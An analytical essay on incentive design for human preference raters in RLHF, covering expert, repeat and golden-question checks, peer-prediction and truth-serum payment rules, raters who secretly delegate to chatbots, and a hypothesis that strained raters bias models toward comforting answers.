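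The case for time limits is stronger than it looks in the table. If a task pays 20 cents and nobody may spend more than a minute on it, every worker who keeps busy earns at least $12 an hour. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) tested limits on how long people could view images they had to label. The effect on performance shrank as viewing time increased, combining several workers' labels kept the data accurate, and workers said they preferred shorter limits. The paper recommends limits to make pay fairer and more predictable.

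People take in a photograph almost at once, but an answer takes time to read. At 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take four minutes, before any checking. A rater with two minutes has to skim, and will notice length, headings and a confident tone more readily than a mistake in the sixth paragraph. Combining several raters' votes won't help if the raters all skim and favour the same features.

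Removing people for poor work probably increases effort, since Ho's workers did less when they had no reason to fear rejection. The effect on feedback raters depends on who decides what counts as poor. Liu and colleagues describe checking by experts as the industry's main form of quality control. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A, and that the rater and the reviewer each report their honest preference. They will agree 58% of the time. A rater who instead always picks the answer most people would like will agree with the reviewer 70% of the time. Removing raters who agree with the reviewer less than 65% of the time would therefore remove many honest raters and keep many who guess what the reviewer wants.

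Some removals are surely deserved. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* quotes a single anonymous post by a worker who said they had made almost $2,000 on the rating platform Outlier and complained that people cheated, then protested when they lost their access and pay. Liu and colleagues point out that bad ratings can also come from exhaustion or lack of expertise. A bonus encourages a tired person to keep going, which may be the wrong response, and it can't teach someone enough chemistry to judge a chemistry answer.

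### Raters who use AI to do the judging

A rater paid per comparison can save time by pasting both answers into a chatbot and asking which is better. The company then pays a person's rate for a judgement it could have bought from a model for much less. It may also wrongly believe it has learned what people prefer.

Researchers have little data on how often feedback raters do this. In *ChatBench*, the researchers worried that a bonus for correct answers would tempt participants to look up the questions on Google or ask ChatGPT, but they saw no evidence of it. Participants' results varied with the chatbot the study gave them, which suggested that most were relying on that one. This offers limited reassurance about raters, because the participants already had a chatbot to help them and the study was short, while a rater may do the same job for months.

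Some quality checks would miss raters who delegate their work to a chatbot. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain as check questions. On most of the six datasets in the study, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons on which it was most certain. A capable chatbot would probably get these right too, so a rater who delegated everything would pass, and might outscore a careful person who made an occasional slip. Checking whether a rater gives the same verdict twice has a similar weakness, because a chatbot may be more consistent than a tired human.

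Developers also use AI judges openly. GPT-4 rated the answers to 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, one of those six datasets, although the paper lists the dataset among "human preference datasets". According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, a family of openly available language models. Developers who choose an AI judge know the ratings come from AI and can compare them with people's, but they can't make that comparison if their raters secretly use AI, because the supposedly human ratings then include AI judgments too.

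The consequences depend on which comparisons raters delegate to a chatbot. If the chatbot catches factual errors that a hurried rater would miss, the ratings may become more accurate. On questions of tone or taste, the ratings would pass the chatbot's tendencies on to the next model.

### Could strained working conditions shift ratings?

The experiments on pay treat careless raters as making random mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed in September 2026 that stressful working conditions might instead push many raters' preferences in the same direction. They use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results.

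As with star ratings, averaging would not remove a shared shift. Let *p₀* be the share of people who would normally prefer one answer to another, *f* the share of judgements that raters make under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. The share that the company records is

*p = p₀ + f × δ*

Suppose two answers are equally popular, raters make 20% of judgements under strain, and strain raises the preference for the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The company records 53% in favour of the comforting answer instead of 50%. Collecting a million more judgements under the same conditions would make the company more certain of the 53% without correcting the error.

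Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula for clustered data, in which the information from a sample shrinks by a factor of

*1 + (n − 1) × ρ*

Here *n* is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With 200 raters to a cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so one judgement from each of 1,000 raters carries about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation raises the standard error on the recorded share from about 1.6 percentage points to about 7.2, which makes the three-point shift harder to detect but no larger. These inputs are all illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among feedback raters.

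Training could then enlarge the shift. Moving from 50% to 53% corresponds to a gap of 0.12 between the reward model's scores for the two answers. In an idealised version of RLHF, this gap multiplies the model's odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training may not reach this result, and later stages may undo the shift.

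Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings, validate them without conditions, mirror their emotions and delay practical advice. They base this on psychological research suggesting that people use their own feelings as evidence in their judgments, and that distress makes people seek comfort. But they are guessing that strained raters will also prefer comforting text written for somebody else. Strained raters might equally become impatient and prefer short, practical answers.

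Psychological strain on raters could affect preference data in two ways. A rater who labels violent material in the morning might still be affected by it when comparing answers in the afternoon. The comparisons themselves can also be distressing when the prompts concern abuse or suicide. Most public evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and public sources rarely show whether the same people also compare answers or what they read beforehand.

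The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation will grow with their exposure to distressing content, which only companies with records of individual raters can check. The other four concern finished models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual ones.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
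- Affected models should offer more validation for each piece of practical redirection.
- On ambiguous prompts about self-harm, they should give fewer formulaic refusals.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for this style by giving models 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases, and collecting at least five answers to each. Software would count validating phrases, hedges and referrals to professional help, and record how early the first validation appears. They would test the measures on three successive versions of one Tülu 3 model.

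That pilot can show whether the measures are reliable, but it can't show that strain caused anything, as its designers acknowledge. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tülu 3, so any style the model learned from them did not come directly from tired human raters. Even in models trained on human ratings, a company might have deliberately produced the predicted pattern by telling raters to reward warmth towards distressed users.

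A company could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning distressing material to some raters for a shift and having all the raters judge the same set of comparisons before and after it. If strain only made people careless, their preferences would move towards 50% on every pair. If the hypothesis is right, they would move towards the comforting answer, including on pairs where that answer was already the favourite. The experiment would need ethical review because it could harm the raters. A company that already assigns this material could start with its existing records, though it would have to allow for changes in the prompts and guidelines over the period they cover.

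If raters' judgements had all shifted in the same direction, the raters would still agree with one another, so checking their agreement would not reveal the shift. Testing the reward model on judgements from the same workforce would miss it for the same reason. If the shift is real, shorter exposure to disturbing material, better psychological support and fairer pay could improve the data as well as the raters' lives.

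## Paying for care that the buyer cannot see

A company that wants to pay feedback raters for being careful needs a score that rises with care. Liu and colleagues build one from the model described earlier, in which a rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A rater with η = 0.8 judges four comparisons in five carefully and guesses on the rest. Half of those guesses match what the rater would have chosen with care, so about one label in ten contradicts their real opinion.

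In the model, η is the same for every comparison. This is a simplification, since people probably skim long answers more often than short ones, but it lets us calculate how much a check can reveal.

### Asking an expert and asking again

Companies commonly have an expert label some of the same comparisons and count how often the rater agrees. A rater who guesses will agree half the time. For a rater who judges carefully, it depends on the pair. If *p* is the probability that a careful rater picks answer A, and *pₑ* is the probability that the expert does, then

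*P(agree with expert) = (1 + c̄η) / 2*

where c̄ is the average over all the pairs of

*c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)*

*c* is 1 if everyone would choose the same answer, and 0 if the rater or the expert is equally likely to choose either answer. When 70% of people prefer answer A and the expert is a typical person, *c* is 0.16, and a careful rater agrees with the expert only 58% of the time.

Liu and colleagues propose a repeat check instead. The company puts some comparisons into the rater's queue twice and counts how often the two labels match. A careful rater may still change their mind on a close call, so the model includes a measure of honest inconsistency, δ. A careful rater's two labels differ with probability δ/2, which gives

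*P(agree with self) = ½ + η(1 − δ) / 2*

Here is how the two checks compare for a rater who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time.

| Check | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, with δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| Expert, with c̄ = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

If the company does 100 repeat checks and passes anyone with fewer than ten mismatches, it would fail about 3% of the fully careful raters and pass about 9% of those with η = 0.8. With 100 expert checks and a cut-off halfway between the two groups' expected scores, it would misclassify about 38% of each group.

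The number of expert checks needed to match 100 repeats follows from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For both checks it is

*I = c² / (1 − c²η²)*

with c̄ in place of *c* for an expert check and 1 − δ for a repeat. At η = 0.8, a repeat carries 1.68 units of information and an expert check 0.096, so it would take roughly 1,800 expert checks to match 100 repeats. A calculation that counts the chance variation in both raters' scores puts the number closer to 2,500. A repeat is also cheaper, because it costs only one more label from an ordinary rater.

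Liu and colleagues also estimated how well expert checks could work on four public datasets. They generously assumed that the checker knows what share of people would prefer each answer. On three of the datasets, a company would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert might have to relabel several hundred of them. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

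### How often careful people change their minds

Repeat checks work this well only if δ is small. Liu and colleagues mostly set it at 0.02 and tried values up to 0.20, but the real figure could be much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of model answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

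In the model, 68% agreement means η(1 − δ) is 0.36. If these people were fully careful, δ was 0.64. The conversion is rough, because they could also choose "about the same", and 75 comparisons from ten people leave a wide margin of error. But if 0.36 is typical, 100 repeats are worth about 150 expert checks at c̄ = 0.3, not 1,800.

A c̄ of 0.3 may be too low for some kinds of comparison. In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, annotators agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. If they were all careful, c̄ was about 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.72 for harmlessness. The annotators had a list of key features for each prompt, which may have increased their agreement. At 0.4, an expert check reveals slightly more than a repeat from people as changeable as the ten in the three-day test.

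People probably change their minds most on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded "slightly better" judgements from its later tests because they were so inconsistent. The model, however, keeps δ constant no matter how evenly matched the answers are, which is why repeat checks look so much better than expert checks on ambiguous datasets. If δ rises on close pairs, both checks get weaker on the same comparisons.

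*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that δ is small. In two preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, it finds that the same person often gave similar items scores 15 or more points apart, which it counts as inconsistent. Some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the items.

A company also can't tell from a repeat score alone whether a rater is careless or indecisive. A score of 86% could come from a rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 or from a fully careful rater with δ = 0.28. Expert checks have a similar problem. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), which had crowd workers compare answers that models wrote from retrieved documents, traces low agreement both to weak workers and to pairs of answers too similar to tell apart. Giving every rater the same check pairs would help, because differences between their scores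 could not then come from the pairs, but a careful but indecisive rater would still look careless.

### Turning the score into pay

Liu and colleagues compare each way of paying with an ideal in which the company can see η and pay for exactly the care it wants. In practice the company has to rely on a score, so it does worse than this ideal. They ask how fast that loss shrinks as the number of checks, *n*, increases.

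The main assumptions are these:

- The rater knows the terms and chooses one level of care for the whole batch.
- Each further bit of care is at least as burdensome as the one before, and improves the data by no more.
- The rater dislikes risk, so an uncertain wage has to be higher on average than a certain one.
- The company knows the rater's preferences well enough to predict how they will respond to the terms.
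- The ideal level of care is somewhere short of perfect.

| Pay | Loss compared with the ideal | Effect of going from 100 checks to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Does not shrink with *n* | None |
| Bonus for reaching a threshold | Proportional to 1/√(*I n* log *n*) | Loss falls to about 26% of its earlier size |
| Linear, a fixed sum per point of score | Proportional to 1/(*I n*) | Loss falls to 10% |

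In the first row, flat pay gives the rater in the model no reason to take care, which is the hidden-effort problem again. The other two rows are theorems about large numbers of checks. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can improve on the linear rate.

Linear pay costs more than the ideal because the score is partly luck. Suppose the company wants η = 0.92, and another percentage point of care takes effort the rater values at $1. With δ = 0.1, the extra care raises the expected repeat score by 0.45 points, so the company has to pay about $2.22 per point of score to make the effort worthwhile. With 100 repeats, luck typically moves the score by 2.8 points and the rater's pay by about $6.

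With expert checks at c̄ = 0.3, the same point of care raises the score by only 0.15 points, so the company has to pay $6.67 per point of score. Luck then typically moves the rater's pay by about $32, and the company must raise the average wage to make up for the extra risk. More checks average out the luck, so the company has to add less. If raters didn't mind risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with a single check.

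A threshold bonus closes the gap more slowly because raters aim just above the threshold. A rater whose expected score is well above it gains almost nothing from further care, so they can take less care until any further drop would noticeably reduce their chance of the bonus. As the number of checks, *n*, grows, the score becomes more accurate and the rater needs a smaller safety margin. Liu and colleagues show that the margin shrinks in proportion to √(log *n* / *n*).

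Suppose the company pays a $100 bonus for a repeat score of at least 86%, and another point of care still costs the rater $1.

| Number of repeats | Care that suits the rater best | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | η ≈ 0.92 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | η ≈ 0.85 | 0.8% |

If the threshold stays the same, ten times as much checking leads the rater to take less care, because a rater who stayed at 0.92 with 1,000 repeats would almost never miss the bonus. The company can raise the threshold to restore the earlier level of care, but the rater will again settle just above it. The rater still has some chance of missing the bonus, and the company has to compensate for that risk.

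This result depends on raters being able to adjust their care in small steps. If they can choose only among a few levels, such as reading both answers properly or not at all, a threshold bonus approaches the ideal exponentially fast, as Frick, Iijima and Ishii had already proved. Raters probably make both kinds of choice, since they can skim a little more or leave a source unopened.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that a threshold gives the company clearer control, because raters will settle close to whatever standard it sets. A threshold is also easier to explain. Keeping the exact threshold secret might stop raters from aiming just above it, and may have done so with Ho's proofreaders, but the theory assumes that raters know the terms.

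The form of the contract may matter less than the quality of the check. In one simulation with invented values for pay and effort and δ = 0.02, Liu and colleagues found that linear pay reduced the company's payoff of about 0.30 by about 0.0123/*n*, or 0.04% with *n* = 100 repeats. In the same example, a threshold bonus reduced it by roughly 0.3%, and linear pay with 100 expert checks at c̄ = 0.3 reduced it by nearly 3%.

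These contracts may also require negative wages. A rater who flips a coin matches their own earlier label half the time, so in the linear example the company might pay only for points above 50% and charge raters who score below that. The simulations allowed base pay below zero. A company can't normally charge its raters for low scores, so it would have to pay more than the model suggests or accept less careful work.

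### Golden questions

Golden questions avoid the problem of honest disagreement if their answers are clear. A careful rater gets them all right and a guesser gets half, so the questions work like expert checks with c̄ = 1. At η = 0.8, about 60 of them give as much information as 100 repeats with δ = 0.1. A rater with η = 0.8 gets each one right 90% of the time, so a company still needs 29 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

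*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred. It warns that using too few leaves the system open to attack, and cites research by Checco, Bates and Demartini on how workers can collude to identify them.

A good golden question must have a clear answer and look like the ordinary tasks, because a rater who can spot the checks can be careful only on those. The paper's method draws golden questions from the comparisons waiting for labels, so that they look like ordinary tasks, and picks the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, so that the answers are clear. The paper suggests that human experts could then review the selection.

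In the Prolific test described earlier, half of the 90 workers received two golden questions that a reward model had chosen, each with an estimated preference above 99.99%. The other half received the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. All the workers knew that their bonus depended only on a check question that looked like the others. The researchers then compared how often people who passed and people who failed gave the expected answer on the other seven pairs.

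| Type of check | Passed both | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Same pairs with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

For both checks, people who passed did better on the rest of the task than people who failed. The gap was wider for the check that used the reward model's choices, but this is weak evidence that it is the better check. The two gaps differ by only 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one question per person. If ten people in each half had failed, chance alone would typically move that figure by about seven points.

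The instructed questions also had a flaw that could explain part of the result. Workers had been told to choose the safer response. But one of the two checks was about using social media to hurt a former partner, and in the printed version the added instruction was to select the response that explained how to do it. Someone who read both responses carefully and chose the safer one would have failed, which would put some careful people in the failing group and make the difference between the groups smaller.

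The results don't show that real golden questions influenced people's behavior more, although the paper suggests they did. People who are good at judging safety would do well on both the golden questions and the other pairs even if nobody changed how carefully they worked. The test also had no group without a bonus. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unassisted raters with and without an accuracy bonus and found no significant difference in accuracy (68.9% with the bonus, 67.3% without).

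### Passing the checks without judging carefully

A rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on repeat checks. The model doesn't account for such a rater, because it assumes that anyone who isn't judging carefully is choosing at random. In the linear example, this rater would earn about $11 more than someone who judged every pair carefully and scored 95%. The company would be paying extra for ratings that give it no information about which answer is better. Swapping the order of the answers on the repeat would catch a rater who always picks the left-hand answer, but not one who goes by length.

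Expert checks might not catch this rater either. Suppose the expert prefers the longer answer 62% of the time, which is about how well length predicted the best answer on Yahoo! Answers. The rater would score 62%, the same as the rater with η = 0.8 in the earlier example and only three points below a fully careful rater.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures two AI judges' self-consistency separately from their agreement with people. Companies have the same reason to measure consistency and agreement separately for human raters.

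Golden questions can catch raters who simply pick the longer answer, but only if the shorter answer is sometimes correct. If a reward model chooses the questions, it may not include enough of these. A model that has learned to favour length will tend to be most confident about pairs in which the longer answer also looks better for other reasons, and it may also confidently prefer some longer answers that are worse. Raters who share the model's bias would then pass, while raters who noticed an error in the longer answer could lose their bonus. As in the multitask model, the pay would reward whatever the check measures.

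Training on those raters' labels could then pass the bias on to the next reward model, which might be used to choose the next set of golden questions. This is an inference from how the method works, and the Prolific test wasn't designed to look for it. Reward models agree closely with recorded human preferences on the most certain pairs, but this is only partly reassuring because the people who made those labels may have had the same bias. A company could guard against the bias by having experts check the facts in each candidate pair and by choosing as many pairs where the shorter answer is right as pairs where the longer one is.

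Golden questions chosen for their certainty are also unusually easy. In the model, raters take equal care over every pair, so their success on easy pairs shows how careful they are on all of them. But if a rater can see at a glance which of two answers recommends smuggling weapons, getting that pair right is weak evidence that they would check a date in the sixth paragraph of a history answer. Golden questions with planted factual errors would test that kind of care better, though they cost more to write.

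Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that a chatbot may pass repeat checks more easily than a person. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person and GPT-4o each labelled the topics of the same news texts twice. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the person's self-agreement was about 0.80 and GPT-4o's was 0.93. Sorting news by topic differs from comparing answers, but if the same pattern holds for comparisons, paying raters for consistency would favour those who delegate the work to a chatbot.

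Paying for accuracy also gives workers less reason to check an AI's answers as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study workers who receive an AI's suggested answer and can either check it or submit it as it is. Checking makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability *p*. They prove that any payment based only on accuracy, including a bonus for golden questions, must grow without limit as *p* approaches zero to keep workers checking.

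In the simplest example, the chance of catching an AI error equals the worker's effort, *e*, and the burden of that effort is *e*²/2. A worker who earns *R* for each correct answer does best with *e* = *R* × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong. If the burden is measured in dollars, the buyer must pay $5 per correct answer to get a worker to catch half the errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

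Their remedy is to plant tasks on which the AI's suggestion is wrong and pay workers a bonus for correcting it. If the company plants one task in ten and sets the bonus at $5, workers again catch half the errors. Bonuses then cost an average of $0.25 per task, however accurate the AI is on the rest. To create the planted tasks, the company can alter the AI's suggestions or reuse mistakes that people have corrected before. The planted errors must look like ordinary ones, or workers will check only the suspicious tasks.

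Yin and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, not with paid workers. It would also be harder to apply to feedback raters who secretly use a chatbot, because the company doesn't control the chatbot's answers. The company would have to find comparisons that chatbots tend to get wrong and a careful person can get right, such as one with a polished answer that contains a subtle factual error. These are nearly the opposite of the pairs a reward model scores with the most confidence, and the company would have to keep replacing them as chatbots improved. The method also needs a known right answer, so it doesn't help with comparisons of style or taste.

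## Paying raters for agreeing with each other

Most preference comparisons have no known answer, and an expert's label is expensive and often just one more opinion. But a company does have many labels from other raters. Economists and computer scientists have designed many payment schemes that use those labels in place of an answer key.

These schemes try to make honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning a rater who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too. But there can be other equilibria. If everyone misreports in the same way, a rater may gain nothing by being the first to stop, and raters may even earn more than if they were all honest.

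### A bonus for matching

In the simplest scheme, the company gives two raters the same comparison and pays both if they choose the same answer. With more raters, it can pay everyone in the majority. Raters only need to guess what the others will choose, which takes no special knowledge.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use a product-review example to show how a matching bonus can suppress honest reports. Their numbers also work for model answers. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one chatty and one formal. In half of the pairs, 85% of people prefer the chatty answer, and in the other half 45% do. Raters know this but can't tell which half a pair comes from.

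A rater who prefers the formal answer can infer that the pair probably comes from the half where chattiness is less popular. Bayes' rule puts the probability at 79%. The chance that another rater prefers the chatty answer is then

*0.79 × 45% + 0.21 × 85% ≈ 54%*

With a $1 bonus for matching another rater, this rater earns 46 cents on average by honestly choosing the formal answer and 54 cents by choosing the chatty one. Honesty is an equilibrium only if raters who prefer either answer expect another rater to agree with them more than half the time. That is plausible when one answer contains an error that most careful readers will find, but it fails when everyone knows which kind of answer is popular.

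### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues' solution, called peer prediction, treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. If a rater chooses the chatty answer, the company calculates a 71% chance that the next rater will choose it too. If the rater chooses the formal answer, the company calculates a 54% chance that the next rater will choose the chatty one. It then pays the rater according to how good the forecast was:

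*pay = k + α × ln(q)*

Here *q* is the probability the forecast gave to the other rater's actual choice. The company can raise α to make careful work worth the effort, and *k* keeps the payments positive. With *k* at $1.50 and α at $1, the payments are as follows.

| Rater's report | Other rater chooses chatty | Other rater chooses formal |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | $1.16 | $0.26 |
| Formal | $0.88 | $0.73 |

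A rater who prefers the formal answer now earns 81 cents on average by saying so and 74 cents by choosing the chatty one. A rater who prefers the chatty answer earns 90 cents by saying so and 83 cents by choosing the formal one. Honest reports earn more because a logarithmic score pays the most, on average, for a forecast with the correct probabilities, which an honest report produces.

Raters don't have to do this arithmetic, but they have to trust the company to do it properly. The company has to know how common each kind of pair is and how people respond to it. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. If raters' beliefs differ from the company's, they may gain by distorting their reports. The paper's remedy is to let them report those beliefs as well.

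Even when all of this holds, two raters who always choose the chatty answer earn $1.16 each time without reading anything, while two honest raters average 87 cents. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing which raters to compare only after they have submitted their reports, which makes it harder for two people to coordinate their answers. This wouldn't stop raters who had each worked out separately that choosing the chatty answer pays more.

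### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the company to know the odds. Each rater gives two reports, their own choice and a prediction of the share of raters who will make each choice. The score for a rater who chose answer *k* is

*ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)*

In this formula, *x* is the actual share of raters choosing an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of the raters' predictions of that share, and *p* is the rater's own prediction. The left-hand term rewards choices that are more common than people predicted, and the sum, which runs over all the answers, rewards accurate predictions.

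An honest minority can do well under this rule because people's own tastes affect their predictions. In the example, people who like the formal answer expect 46% of others to choose it, while everyone else expects 29%. Someone who likes the formal answer therefore has reason to think the average prediction is too low. Choosing it honestly earns this rater an average of 0.15 points from the left-hand term, while switching to the chatty answer loses 0.19.

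Honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough raters and they start from the same beliefs about how preferences vary. Prelec's proof assumes an unlimited number of raters, but a company may collect only a few labels per comparison. Later versions work with small groups, but *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that in one of them, raters earn the maximum reward if they all give the same answer every time. Asking for predictions also makes each comparison slower.

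### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted a rule that would reward effort as well as honesty without asking for predictions. Their rule uses the fact that each rater labels many items. In its simplest form, the payment for a shared comparison is

*pay = (1 if the raters agree on the shared comparison) − (1 if they agree across two unrelated ones)*

To calculate the amount subtracted, the company takes one comparison that only the first rater labelled and another that only the second rater labelled, and checks whether they chose the same letter, "A" or "B". Since the raters judged different pairs of answers, this check shows how often they would agree just because of their general habits.

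Suppose the stake is $1, the better answer is equally likely to appear as "A" or "B", and length is unrelated to quality. Two raters could behave in any of these ways.

| What both raters do | Agree on the shared comparison | Agree across unrelated ones | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Always choose "A" | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
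| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $0.50 |

Raters who always choose "A" agree on everything, including unrelated comparisons, so the subtraction cancels their reward. Under a simple matching bonus, they would have earned the full dollar.

The rule fails badly when both raters always choose the longer answer. They agree on every shared comparison, but because the longer answer appears as "A" only half the time, they agree on only half of the unrelated comparisons. This looks like excellent judgement to the company. The two raters earn almost three times as much as a careful pair, and neither can earn more by being the only one to start judging carefully, because a careful rater matched with one who chooses by length would earn nothing on average.

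Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under their rule, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. But in their model, each item has a right answer, a rater who tries finds it more than half the time, and a rater who doesn't try can only guess at random. The proof fails when lazy raters can agree by judging answers on length rather than guessing. The theorem also assumes that raters see no difference between tasks before they start and don't know whom the company will compare them with. Raters don't need to know how often each answer is right, and the company only needs to know that these frequencies aren't too uneven.

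A company could stop raters from earning money by always choosing the longer answer if it recorded labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "A" and "B". Those raters would then agree on unrelated comparisons too and earn nothing. They could still coordinate on bullet points, confident wording or the number of links, and the company would have to anticipate each of these.

### Coordinating on cheap signals

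In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that the problem affects more than one rule. They mainly discuss students who grade one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, but has to read it to judge the argument. If all the students grade by appearance, they can agree without reading the essays or talking to each other first.

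Their theorems cover schemes that use only the raters' reports and don't rely on advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. For any such scheme, there are situations in which every rater would be better off if they all reported a signal that takes no effort to observe instead of their careful judgement. The proof uses a signal with exactly the same statistical pattern as careful judgements, so that two raters agree on it just as often. Because payment depends only on the reports, the scheme has to pay the same for both, and raters who report the signal avoid the effort of judging carefully.

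Raters may not always coordinate on a low-effort answer, but a company can't rule it out by choosing a cleverer formula of this kind. Miller's original scheme falls outside the theorem because it requires knowing the distribution, and Prelec's does because it requires an unlimited crowd. However, knowing the distribution didn't remove the profitable lie in the chatty example.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had offered some protection against random guessing. If there is any chance that the company will compare a rater with a trusted person who judges carefully, everyone flipping coins is no longer an equilibrium, because a rater who starts working will earn more. The stakes must be high enough for that small chance to justify the effort. But the result doesn't cover other shortcuts, such as judging by length. In the example with a $1 stake, a rater whose peers all judge by length would gain by judging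 carefully only if trusted people made up about 74% of the matches, even if careful judging took no effort.

### Occasional checks against the truth

The remedy that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose is to stop paying for agreement with other raters. The company gets a trusted evaluation of a few randomly chosen items, pays raters according to how well they agree with it, and pays a flat amount for everything else. If checks are random and raters can't spot them, careful work pays when

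*s × (y_careful − y_cheap) ≥ c*

where *s* is the chance of a check, the two *y* terms are the average pay on a checked item for careful judging and for following the cheap signal, and *c* is the burden of careful work. If care takes 9 cents' worth of effort and raises average pay on a checked comparison by 90 cents, the company has to check one comparison in ten. What other raters do makes no difference, so each rater does best by being careful whether or not anyone else is.

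Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under mild conditions, paying for agreement on the comparisons that the company doesn't check never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. This holds for all the schemes they consider. The payments can even increase the number, because the checks have to outweigh the raters' incentive to agree with each other. Suppose the company used the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule for everything, with a $5 stake and a trusted person as the partner on checked comparisons. Careful raters would still earn 90 cents per comparison, but raters who all followed length would earn $2.50 on each unchecked one. The company would have to check about 68% of comparisons before everyone was better off being careful.

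Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required, but they left out the formal argument. The result in favour of checks is also limited, because it covers only the number of checks, not the cost of rewards. That makes sense for grades and points but less so for wages. The result also assumes that a trusted evaluation is available and that careful raters will agree with it more often than lazy ones. Golden questions are one way to meet that condition.

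A company with few trusted evaluators could try an arrangement that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed for peer grading. Trusted evaluators check a small top layer of raters, whose ratings are used to check the layer below, and so on. Each rater has to know which layer they are in and believe that the people above them are working carefully.

### Experiments with real people

*Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the largest test of peer prediction as a game. They recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk and told them a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, players visited a house that gave out two kinds of sweet in one of two proportions. Each player privately saw one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check these claims, and paid players by comparing them. People played for 20 or 30 rounds, mostly in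 groups of three or four, and could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

One of the paper's payment rules gives players a reason to lie. Each player averages $0.91 a round if everyone tells the truth, but gets $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone always claims the same sweet, depending on which sweet it is.

Under this kind of payment rule, most players coordinated on claims that revealed nothing. The researchers then tried rules under which everyone making the same claim either paid less than honesty or was not an equilibrium. These rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't get them to tell the truth. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

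This is good evidence that people can find a profitable lie without talking to each other, at least with practice. The lie was easier to find than it would be for most feedback raters, since the same group played together repeatedly and saw one another's claims. The instructions also made clear that misreporting was acceptable. Players could see their sweet without effort, so the honesty of those who weren't paid by peer prediction doesn't show that flat pay makes raters read carefully.

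Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have gone better. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their score made them more truthful. *Trick or Treat* describes a survey of psychologists by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the truth-serum group admitted to more questionable research practices than the control group.

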